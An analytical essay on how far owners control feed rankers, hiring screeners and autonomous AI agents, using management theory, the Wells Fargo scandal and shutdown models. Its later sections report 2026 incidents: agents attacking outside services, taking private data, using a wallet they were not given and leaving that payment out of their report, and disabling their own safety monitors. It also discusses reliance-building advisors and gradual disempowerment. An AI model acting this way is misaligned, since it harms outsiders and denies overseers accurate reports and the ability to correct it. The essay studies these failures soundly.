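Suppose a few editors can assemble 1,000 feeds a day by hand and get 95% of them right, while a ranker makes a million a day and gets 80% right. Delegating to the ranker increases the number of good feeds from 950 to 800,000, but it also increases the number of bad ones from 50 to 200,000, and the owner no longer knows what is in any particular feed. An owner who wants as many people as possible to have a good feed has gained control, but one who wants nobody to have a bad feed has lost it.

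Delegation extends control only while the owner can check the results and take the task back. Chin and colleagues also point out that a subsystem with more freedom can handle more situations but may use that freedom to pursue other goals, and that rules preventing this usually make it less capable. For instance, if an owner forbade a ranker to show any post about politics, the feed would be of little help to someone deciding how to vote.

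### Control gaps

How much control people need may depend on what the system can do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the debate has focused too much on "responsibility gaps", cases where nobody seems to be responsible for the harm a machine causes. They consider that idea incoherent and propose looking at control gaps instead. A control gap exists when the causal control an agent exercises does not match the moral control it should have or imitate. For example, a feed ranker strongly affects what millions of people see but may not take into account whether it harms them.

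The same partial control can be enough for one system and too little for another. A recipe recommender with no moral sense can usually do nothing worse than suggest a bad dinner, so an occasional check and a way to turn it off may be enough. A hiring screener under the same controls could keep people out of work for years.

Giving people meaningful control is one of four ways Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest to close control gaps. The others are making artificial agents into moral agents, engineering for safety, and using social control. For example, an automatic limit that stops a trading system after a certain loss can make it much safer even if nobody is watching. But a safe system may still pursue a goal that the people who live with it would never have chosen, and safety engineering gives them no say in that goal.

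*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) agrees that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective, but would keep a narrower version rather than abandon it, splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Both approaches separate the problem of who should answer for harm from the problem of a badly controlled machine. A company that pays for every mistake its screener makes may have settled who answers for the harm without improving its control over the screener.

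Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also apply their analysis to collective agents, such as companies. This complicates the idea of a company controlling its ranker, because a company can have a lot of power but too little moral control over how it uses that power.

### Which components can replace others

Partial control is less worrying if the components a person has can do the work of those they lack. Several of the six can do this, within limits:

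| Missing component | What can partly replace it | When the replacement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Controlled experiments | Nobody measures the effect that matters |
| Predicting effects | A gradual release and a quick rollback | The harm is permanent or appears late |
| Choosing the objective | Overrides on a large scale, or a threat to leave or switch off | There are too many cases, or nobody believes the threat |
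| Intervening | Rules and automatic limits set in advance | Nobody foresaw the situation |
| Reversing | Good forecasts, or compensation | The forecast is wrong, or money can't repair the harm |
| Switching off | Blocking everything the system produces | The system acts through channels that nobody can block |

Prediction and reversal are the clearest example of components that can replace each other. Suppose a change has an 80% chance of gaining a platform $10 million and a 20% chance of doing $100 million of harm. Launching it with neither ability would lose $12 million on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100). If engineers can roll it back after a tenth of the harm has happened, the average gain is $6 million. If they can't roll it back but can forecast the result with 90% accuracy, and launch only when the forecast is good, the average gain is $5.2 million. With both abilities it is $7 million,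 so the second adds much less than the first. But if the harm is permanent, only forecasting helps.

The objective is much harder to replace. A person could have all five of the other components and still spend every day correcting a system that keeps optimizing for somebody else's goal. Overrides can come close to a new objective if software applies them to everything, as when Twitter's engineers multiplied the scores of all of Musk's posts, but this more or less amounts to rewriting the objective. Someone who can switch off a valuable system or take their business elsewhere can also bargain over its objective. OpenAI had this leverage over Cursor, but an individual user who threatens to leave a platform of a billion people does not have it.

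An owner who chooses a system's objective also needs at least a way to correct or stop the system. Without one, the owner has to get the objective right the first time, which is the situation Wiener warned about.

Nearly all these replacements depend on someone noticing what the system does, which requires knowing what to look for. At least some understanding therefore seems necessary.

It is less clear whether one person's abilities can make up for another's. Chin and colleagues allow a group to be in control, so a company could control its ranker even if no single employee did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Their requirement is sensible for large organizations, because an engineer who knows about a danger can help an executive stop it only if the two talk.

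The small employer with the hiring screener controls whom it interviews if it is willing to read the applications itself, but not how the screener judges people. Applicants whose files nobody opens therefore depend on the choices of an integrator and a vendor who have probably never heard of them.

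## How managers control employees, as a standard of comparison

An employer that doesn't know how its hiring software judges applicants may not know how its recruiters judge them either. It can't observe the recruiters' thoughts or predict everything they will do. Yet people ordinarily say that managers control their firms, so one could argue that managers also control software if they can understand and predict it as well as they can their employees.

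Managers clearly don't understand how their employees' brains work, but it is less certain that they control their firms. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) reports that he and other organization theorists doubted that most hierarchies pass control accurately from top to bottom. Still, firms do build cars and pay wages on time, so managers must have methods of getting results that don't require this understanding. The argument depends on whether those methods also work on software.

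### Watching the work, measuring results or sharing aims

Ouchi's answer depends on two things: whether managers know how the work produces results, and whether they can measure the results.

| | Managers can measure the results | Managers can't measure the results |
|---|---|---|
| They know how the work produces results | Control behavior or output (the Apollo moon program) | Control behavior (a tin-can factory) |
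| They don't know | Control output (a fashion boutique) | Rely on shared norms (a research laboratory) |

A supervisor in a can factory who sees every step done correctly knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can measure the sales and markdowns of each buyer it employs. The Apollo program could have either supervised the work or measured its results, and it chose to watch every step because a single failure would have done too much harm.

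A research laboratory cannot easily judge its employees' performance, because a discovery may take decades to prove its worth. It hires people who absorbed their profession's values during long training, and it reinforces those values through seminars and publications. Ouchi calls this clan control. Clan control needs little supervision, but a group can stray far from its goals before anyone corrects it, and high turnover destroys this form of control. Ouchi (1980) adds that clan control is efficient when people's goals differ little and their performance is hard to judge.

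Supervising employees takes a lot of labor. At a parts distributor that Ouchi studied, 22 employees could buy about 100,000 different items a year because they used competing bids to judge a fair price. The warehouses needed about 1,400 employees, including about 150 managers to supervise the others.

Engineers can inspect every step of a feed ranker's calculation, but they don't know which steps leave a user better off, so controlling its behavior has limited value. They can control its output where they can measure it, as with clicks and time in the app, but many effects on people are hard to measure. Managers of research laboratories have the same problem and rely on shared norms instead, but a ranker trained only to predict reactions has no such norms.

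### Who decides when the boss doesn't know

Managers can also lose control to their subordinates without giving up any of their rights. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a manager who knows enough about a decision picks the option she prefers. Otherwise she accepts her subordinate's proposal, if he has one, because she might choose something worse on her own.

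Suppose the manager is informed about 5% of decisions and the subordinate about 90%, independently of each other:

| Who is informed | Share of decisions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, with or without the subordinate | 5% | The manager chooses |
| Only the subordinate | 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% | The manager approves his proposal |
| Neither | 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% | Nothing |

The manager has the right to make every decision, but the subordinate effectively makes about 86% of them.

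This may suit her well. If his preferred option is worth 80% as much to her as her own, she gets 0.05 + 0.855 × 0.8, or 73% of what she would get by always having her way. If it is worth only 20% as much, she gets 22%. Most of her success therefore comes from having a subordinate who wants roughly what she wants. Her formal authority makes a difference only when both are informed and they disagree. In the 80% case, giving it up would reduce what she gets by less than one percentage point, provided both stayed as well informed as before.

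Aghion and Tirole show that managers are more likely to approve a proposal unexamined when a decision is urgent. A platform's executives are in a more extreme position, because a ranker orders a feed faster than anyone could read one post. Aghion and Tirole also suggest identifying who holds real authority by looking at whom people try to win over. People who want an audience on a feed study which posts the ranker places high, and few try to win over the chief executive, which suggests that the ranker holds more of the real authority.

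But Aghion and Tirole also identify a drawback to checking employees' work that doesn't apply to software. A manager who checks more often also overrules more often, which gives subordinates less reason to look for good ideas. Firms can therefore benefit from overloading their managers, who then have less time to interfere. A ranker has no motivation to lose, so its owner can inspect as many of its decisions as money allows without making its work worse.

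### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Managers who control employees through output targets can see those targets met and still get little of what they wanted. Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, pressed its branch staff to sell more products to each customer, aiming for eight per household. Many employees met their targets by opening accounts customers had not requested, although the bank's rules forbade it.

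In September 2016, federal regulators and the authorities in Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million on Wells Fargo. The bank's own review had identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorized. A wider review in 2017 raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts. These figures are deliberately broad because the reviewers looked for suspicious patterns and could not establish what each customer had agreed to. In 2020, Wells Fargo paid $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

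Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for improper sales practices, but the remaining staff still had the same sales targets. This was like removing bad posts from a feed without changing the objective of the algorithm that ranks them. The bank dropped its product sales goals for branch staff in October 2016.

Goodhart's law describes this outcome, and the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained its cause in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The employee will do some work even without a bonus.

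Suppose a banker on a flat salary willingly works 40 hours a week and divides them as the bank asks. She spends 20 hours selling and 20 checking that customers want and understand what they are buying. Both tasks are essential, so the bank values her week by multiplying the hours spent on each, 20 × 20 = 400. It then introduces a bonus for selling, the only task it can measure. She now works 45 hours, all on selling, because checking is just as tiring and earns no bonus. The value of her week falls to 45 × 0 = 0, although her sales figures more than double.

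Even a tiny bonus has that effect in this simple model. Real bankers have consciences and fear being caught, so the shift is usually less complete. Holmström and Milgrom's remedies include paying a flat salary when important work is hard to measure, and giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

The second remedy also works for a feed, where one system can rank posts while another checks them for fraud. The first, a flat salary, does not carry over, because it works only if the employee is already somewhat willing to do the job properly. If the owner of a ranker removes its objective, the ranker has no basis for ordering posts. The owner must either find a way to measure what the current objective leaves out or accept that the ranker will ignore it.

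### What contracts leave out

Employers rely on this willingness partly because they can't write down everything they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function, which scores its behavior during training, to an employment contract. An ideal contract would set the reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts never do, because drafting costs money and people can't imagine every situation, can't describe some clearly, and can't prove others to a court.

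Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Law and custom supply these missing terms.

Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, but nothing comparable fills them. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The boat went around in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and propose research into AI that can fill gaps the way people do.

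Some gaps in an organization's rules are deliberate. Ouchi notes that an organization can write a few rules that cover 90% of events and let superiors settle the rest as they come up. Platforms do something similar when they launch a ranker with an imperfect objective and revise the objective later. But an employee who meets an unforeseen case can stop and ask, while a ranker scores the post anyway unless engineers have programmed it to pass such cases to a person.

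Scholars disagree about how well the comparison with a disloyal employee fits. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that human agents often cause harm because of their motives, whereas AI agents often cause it because they can't handle an unfamiliar task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a conflict of interest whenever a system's reward differs from what people want, even if the system never plans against anyone. Both kinds of failure are real, but they need different remedies. Better training helps a customer service program that misstates a refund policy, but it would make a ranking system with a bad objective pursue that objective more effectively.

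### Where software is harder to control, and where it is easier

The comparison with employees doesn't always come out in their favor:

| Feature | Employees | A ranker or screener | Which is easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared background norms | Most know what an instruction takes for granted | Has only what its training and rules supply | Employees |
| Refusing and reporting | Can resign or go to a regulator | Applies whatever objective it has, but can leave logs | Software for its owner, employees for everyone else |
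| Sanctions | Can lose pay, a job or their freedom | Can't be punished, but engineers can retrain it | Depends on whether engineers know what to change |
| Speed | Usually slow enough for others to notice | Can do great damage before anyone reacts | Employees |
| Identical copies | Make different mistakes | Repeats a mistake everywhere, though one repair fixes every copy | Employees before the mistake is found, software afterwards |
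| Inspection | Resent close monitoring and may hide things | Engineers can rerun a case as often as they like | Software |
| Replacement | Takes weeks or months | Takes minutes if a good version exists | Software |

Employees can refuse orders, which makes them harder for a manager to control but safer for other people. Aghion and Tirole argue that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal. Current and former employees helped *The Los Angeles Times* expose the sales pressure at Wells Fargo in 2013. If software had opened the unauthorized accounts, the evidence might have been in logs that only the bank could read.

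The law also treats an agent's consent as essential. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent consents to act for another person's benefit and under their control, which software does not do. This affects who is responsible for a ranker more than how reliable the ranker is, because a court can ask whether an employee broke a promise but has to look for the people behind a ranker.

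Punishing software directly makes little sense. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Engineers could program an AI system to protect its own funds, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that incentive pay does not work on artificial agents. But training is a more direct tool than a bonus. No manager can change a banker's dispositions overnight, whereas engineers can retrain a model, provided they can tell whether the new version is better.

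An automated system can work faster than an employee and can be copied, so one mistake can do more damage. The roughly 2.1 million accounts and applications in Wells Fargo's first review come to about 400 for each employee the bank fired. A program that opened one account a second would reach 2.1 million in 24 days, and 100 copies would take about six hours.

Copies of a program also make the same errors. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan officers, each with an independent 1% chance of misreading a new rule. On average ten will misread it, and their managers may notice that these ten make unusual decisions. If one program makes all the decisions and has the same 1% chance of error, the error will probably not occur, but if it does, it will affect every applicant to whom the rule applies. The average amount of harm is the same, but managers could not detect the program's error by comparing its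 decisions with a colleague's.

Software's clearest advantage over employees is that it is easier to inspect. Ouchi warns that close monitoring offends employees' sense of autonomy, so they do only what they must and then need even closer monitoring. Testing software doesn't cause this problem. An employer can send a screening program the same application under a thousand different names, while a recruiter would become suspicious after two or three. But someone has to run these tests, and an employer that rents its screening program may need the vendor's permission.

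### How much the comparison proves

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses such comparisons to argue against the AI researcher Paul Christiano's fear that, as AI systems become more capable, they will pursue easily measured goals so effectively that people end up worse off. Hanson says the large literature on agency problems has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Most of its models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses are usually modest. He asks whether a twelve-year-old king would really be worse off with more capable advisers.

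*And the AI would have got away with it too, if* responds that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop agents from abusing their power. History gives this reply some support. Edward V of England became king at twelve in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector, Richard, had taken the throne. Richard's ability didn't help Edward once nobody could make Richard keep to his role as protector.

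Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent harder to control. But he also lists things that do, including hidden actions, noisy information about results and agents that can easily coordinate. Information about a feed's slow effects on its users is noisy, and some of those effects are hidden. Whether these problems are worse with software than with employees depends on the system, so a general comparison can't show which is harder to control.

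Economists do not expect complete control even over people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains agency costs, which the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out in 1976. These are what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the "residual loss" from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have chosen. A sensible employer stops adding monitoring when it would cost more than it saves, and accepts the remaining loss. So the employee argument does refute the view that controlling a system requires understanding it fully and foreseeing everything it does, because no one has ever controlled a firm by that standard.

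The comparison with managers does not show that any particular form of partial control is enough. A manager's control over employees depends on many things the manager did not create, such as criminal law, professional training and colleagues who might object. An owner who claims to control an automated screener as well as they would control a recruiter would have to show what replaces these safeguards. Regular tests on different groups of applicants and a person with the power to suspend the screener might be enough, but the right to cancel the subscription would not be if nobody would notice a reason to cancel.

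Matching a manager's control may also be too low a standard. Wells Fargo's executives chose the sales targets, could fire anyone who cheated and could have ended the program at any time. They had more of the components of control than most owners have over a rented screener, but employees still opened accounts that customers had never asked for.

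## From platform algorithms to autonomous AI agents

Wells Fargo's employees could harm customers in ways executives had not ordered because their jobs let them open accounts and submit applications. An AI agent is more like those employees than like a feed ranker, which can only put posts in order. The agent works toward a goal in many steps, choosing each action based on the last result, and it may run code, send messages, spend money or use other organizations' systems.

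### Three inferences from rankers to agents

One could infer that because owners still command their algorithms, they will be able to command agents. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and they describe many forms of control between trusting a model completely and having a person approve every action. These include audits, circuit breakers that stop a system at a preset threshold, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs. They also expect companies to give a system important decisions only after it has done well at lesser ones, and they think that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable.

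Narayanan and Kapoor treat social media feeds as a partial exception to their case. They point out that self-driving car companies with better safety records have also done better commercially, whereas market forces arguably failed to make social media companies serve the public. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but researchers still disagree about how feeds affect people.

More pessimistically, today's partial control may be an early form of a much wider loss. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. Even if no AI system seeks power, replacing that work with AI would give institutions less reason to look after people and deprive people of the income and bargaining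 power they use to steer.

Kulveit and colleagues say people have already delegated some choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics. They think recommenders and A/B tests have made content more addictive. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich but make few of the decisions that matter, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

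*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the system or take decisions back. Whether they can is a useful test, since an owner who delegates a million decisions a day but could resume making them next week has lost much less control than one who delegates a thousand and can't take them back.

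Others deny that experience with older technology is a good guide to AI at all. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that even if AI's effects are gradual, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the view that control is enough without alignment, which means AI systems having goals that fit what people want. On this view, ranking algorithms and AI agents differ too much for either of the other inferences to hold.

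### What changes in each component

| Component | Feed ranker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Engineers can rerun the calculation of a score | Engineers can read a record of its steps, often with written reasoning |
| Predicting effects | It chooses from a known list of posts | It combines actions in more ways than anyone can list |
| Choosing the objective | Engineers set weights and training targets | Developers set training rewards, and users add instructions in words |
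| Intervening | Staff can change what later feeds contain | An action may be complete before anyone sees it |
| Reversing | The owner holds the old model and the logs | Other organizations may have to repair their own systems |
| Switching off | The owner stops its own servers | The owner must also stop anything the agent started elsewhere |

AI agents are harder to predict than platform algorithms because their actions combine into sequences. An agent that can take any of 20 actions at each of 50 steps has 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences. No tester could list all the harmful ones, even though most sequences would never occur. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of staying within its authorized scope at each step, independently of the others, it has only a 61% chance of doing so for 500 steps (0.999⁵⁰⁰). A ranking algorithm may misplace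 posts far more often, but one misplaced post usually does little damage.

Experiments help less when a single action can do serious harm. If an agent never leaves its scope in 10,000 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean about 300 incidents a day if customers gave the agent a million tasks a day. A platform can limit the harm of a bad ranker by using it for only 1% of users, but testing an agent on 1% of customers doesn't limit what it might do to people who aren't customers.

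If an agent takes 500 actions and a reviewer spends 30 seconds approving each one, the review takes more than four hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that companies that require approval of every action will either have reviewers who approve everything or lose business to less careful rivals. A reviewer who checks only the ten actions that change something outside the company needs five minutes. But software then has to identify those ten correctly, and an agent can also do harm by reading private data without changing anything.

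RTL Today reports that the computer scientist Hussein Abbass considers an emergency stop feasible for a centralized system fully under its operator's control, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software, files or machines. A ranking algorithm is normally centralized, and an agent may be too if its developer gives it few permissions.

How much rankers and agents differ therefore depends partly on what people allow them to do. An agent that may only suggest ten products from a catalog is almost a ranker. If a ranker's top choice triggers an automatic purchase, the system has begun to act like an agent. This weakens the claim that the two are too different to compare, but only when owners are willing to restrict what their agents can do.

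### Agents outside their authorized scope

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that the incident also reached four other services. By the beginning of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity connected to its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters.

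Two weeks later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, all from June, and classified two as critical. In one of these, a model that was supposed to look up public information entered an organization's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. In a less serious case, a model needed to pay for something and used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, writes that the wallet held test currency and that the model left the payment out of its report.

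OpenAI took a long time to find these incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune, reports that the company discovered three of the four only in August or September. OpenAI identified the June 26 payment in September, at least 67 days later. By then, its list had grown to 19 incidents, most from May or June.

By comparison, OpenAI took about three days to recognize the problem with its flattering model, which millions of people were using and could complain about. An organization may not notice that an agent has entered its system, and if it does, it may not know whose agent it was. The developer therefore has to find such incidents in its own records.

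In the wallet case, the record included written reasoning that had raised the question of permission, so a monitor reading it might have stopped the payment. A ranker's scores contain no such warning. But nobody can read every record, and the software developers use to check agents is also unreliable. In the other critical case, involving hospital-bed data, the second model that graded the work did not consistently flag the unauthorized behavior.

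Such grading errors can affect an agent's objective, because developers use grades as rewards in training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that graders may have rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating that the graders missed, which would have made cheating more likely. This hypothesis about the cause of the Hugging Face attack has not been confirmed. If it is right, OpenAI's agents acquired part of their objective without anyone choosing it, much as a ranker can acquire a political slant that appears in none of its weights.

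Agents can also interfere with the tools used to monitor them. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that this happened on October 3 and 6, during internal coding work, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation yet. Kalman's model assumes that the system's behavior doesn't change how the measurements work. An ordinary ranking algorithm fits that assumption because it cannot edit the dashboard, though it may do harm that the dashboard doesn't show.

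California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). Even if the allegation is accurate, the count does not give a failure rate without the number of tests. Eighty failures would be a rate of one in 12,500 over a million tests, but one in 12.5 over a thousand.

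Public counts of incidents are probably too low as well. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns of underreporting and cites incidents from May and June that became known only later. Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, so a developer that searched its records less carefully or published less could look safer than it is.

### What the pauses show

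Some AI developers have stopped parts of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

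In September, OpenAI paused training again after further incidents, this time for its latest models. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had added safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

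These decisions are good evidence that developers can still halt training and hold back a product. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI lost lower-level control over what some agents did but kept higher-level control over whether to train and release new models.

The pauses also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system that fails early tests will not get more important work. But their argument depends on early failures doing little harm. In 2026 the tests harmed outsiders, and some failures went unnoticed for months, so nobody could respond to them during that time.

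A pause in training is also a weaker test of control than withdrawing a product, because customers don't yet depend on the model and shelving a release gives up only future income. If the September pause stopped all use of agents inside OpenAI, it didn't do so for long, since the two agents that weakened their monitors were working there in early October.

Other people can limit the harm when a developer's control fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written before the July attack, urges governments to strengthen the defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids instead of restricting which models companies can release. It focuses on people who misuse AI, but a well-defended hospital is also safer from an agent that nobody told to attack it. Stronger defenses would reduce the damage without giving the agent's owner any more control.

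*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers worse cases, in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible. The paper recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents where regaining control is extremely costly. Where it is impossible, the paper recommends investing immediately in limiting what an AI could attack, since nobody could do much afterwards. The June incidents seem less serious than either kind, because OpenAI found most of them long after the agents had finished their tasks.

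### Formal conditions for control through shutdown

An off switch gives people control only if they know when to use it and can bear the result. Carey and Everitt (2023) made this precise in *Human Control*. In their model, a system acts, and a person who sees some of what it is doing either asks it to stop or lets it continue. The system then stops or carries on, and the person ends up better or worse off.

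Let H = 0 mean that the person asks for a shutdown, and S = 0 that the system has shut down along with any other agents it created. U is the value of the outcome to the person, with zero as a neutral level. There are three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system always shuts down when asked, even in situations that would not normally arise.
- Vigilance: if E[U | what the person knows] < E[U with S = 0 | what the person knows], then H = 0. The person asks for a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping.
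- Caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Stopping does not leave the person worse off than the neutral level, on average.

If a system is obedient, cautious and keeps the person vigilant, it cannot leave the person worse off than neutral on average. A vigilant person asks for a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies. In all other cases, continuing is expected to be at least as good as stopping. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution means that always stopping would be at least neutral on average.

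Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that its developers have trained to keep people talking. Suppose a conversation has a value of 2 for 70% of users and −5 for the other 30%, and stopping has a value of 0. If nobody stops, the average value is −0.1. If the unhappy 30% ask to stop and the chatbot obeys, the average rises to 1.4.

Suppose users depend on the chatbot so heavily that stopping is worth −6. The unhappy users are better off continuing at −5, so they don't ask to stop, and the average falls back to −0.1. The switch is useless even though the chatbot would obey any request to stop and every user has judged correctly. Caution rules out systems that avoid shutdown by becoming indispensable.

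A ranking algorithm trivially meets the obedience condition toward its owner because it creates no other agents and cannot stop the owner from shutting down its servers. Whether it also meets the condition toward users depends on the platform's design. Facebook and Instagram did not meet it when they returned users who had switched off the profiled feed to that same feed.

Vigilance and caution can fail even with a ranking algorithm. An owner who measures only engagement may not see a reason to stop it, and stopping it may be expensive. Both conditions can fail for the same reasons with an autonomous agent. The agent's owner also has to secure obedience, because the agent may have started processes on machines the owner doesn't control.

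Carey and Everitt also describe a system that disregards requests but works out what the person values and stops whenever stopping would be better. Such a system might serve the person well, but the person would not control it, because it would not obey even if they changed their mind and simply wanted it to.

Training a system to meet all three conditions is difficult because vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the person, which the developer doesn't fully know. One older proposal, utility indifference, gives the system a compensating reward if someone shuts it down, so that it gains nothing by resisting. But the system then has no incentive to prepare for a shutdown either, and might create other agents that keep running.

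### Dependence on agents

The revenue problem applies to agents in almost the same way as to rankers. Agents also add a new problem because they can replace the people who would have to take over if the agents were turned off. A platform can show posts newest first without hiring anyone, but a company that turns off an agent that handles insurance claims needs people who can handle those claims.

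Suppose an insurer replaces 90 of its 100 claims staff with AI agents and then has to stop using them. If it can hire and train 10 people a month, it needs nine months to get back to 100. By then it has a backlog of four and a half months' work. If it had kept 50 people, it would have needed five months and built up a backlog of one and a half months' work.

Competition makes it costly to keep those 50. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that don't. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and companies stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. The insurer might then find few trained claims handlers to hire, even if it had the money.

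Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new work instead, such as monitoring AI systems and specifying exactly what those systems should do. More people would then be able to notice trouble. But the insurer would still have to give its staff some claims to handle, or their skill would fade.

Reliance can grow in individual users too. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice. In the model, reliance is the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice, and it changes with each use:

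next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.05 and δ is 0.02, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 37% of the time after ten uses, and that share approaches 71% with continued use.

Oberman proves that as a person relies more on an advisor, they can guarantee less of what they want through their own choices, even though they remain free to ignore any single piece of advice. An advisor rewarded for approval may gain from building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, building reliance benefits the advisor in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. Resetting the advisor's memory often enough removes this incentive but doesn't restore what the person has already lost.

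The model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, and it doesn't establish that real assistants build reliance this way. But it could apply to a feed's recommendations as well as to an assistant's, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that feeds and assistants belong to the same process.

### Evidence that would decide between the inferences

The three inferences lead to different expectations about the next few years:

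| Inference | What would favor it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners will command agents as they command rankers | Developers find incidents within hours, and companies withdraw profitable agents when they find a fault | Discovery still takes months as agents get wider permissions |
| Partial control is an early form of a wider loss | Companies that keep staff able to take over lose business, and drills for running without agents fail | Companies regularly take work back from agents and keep operating |
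| Rankers and agents differ too much to compare | Most serious incidents are of kinds that rankers cannot cause, and firms that manage rankers well do no better with agents | Agents with narrow permissions prove about as predictable as rankers |

These results could differ between components. An owner might be able to shut down an agent but not reverse its actions, or might be able to reverse all of them but not shut it down without unacceptable losses.

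The evidence from 2026 supports the argument from difference on prediction and reversal, while the developers' pauses support the more hopeful view on stopping. There is much less evidence about dependence, because few companies have tried to run without the agents that replaced their staff. A company could test its dependence on agents by switching them off for a day and counting how many cases the remaining employees complete.
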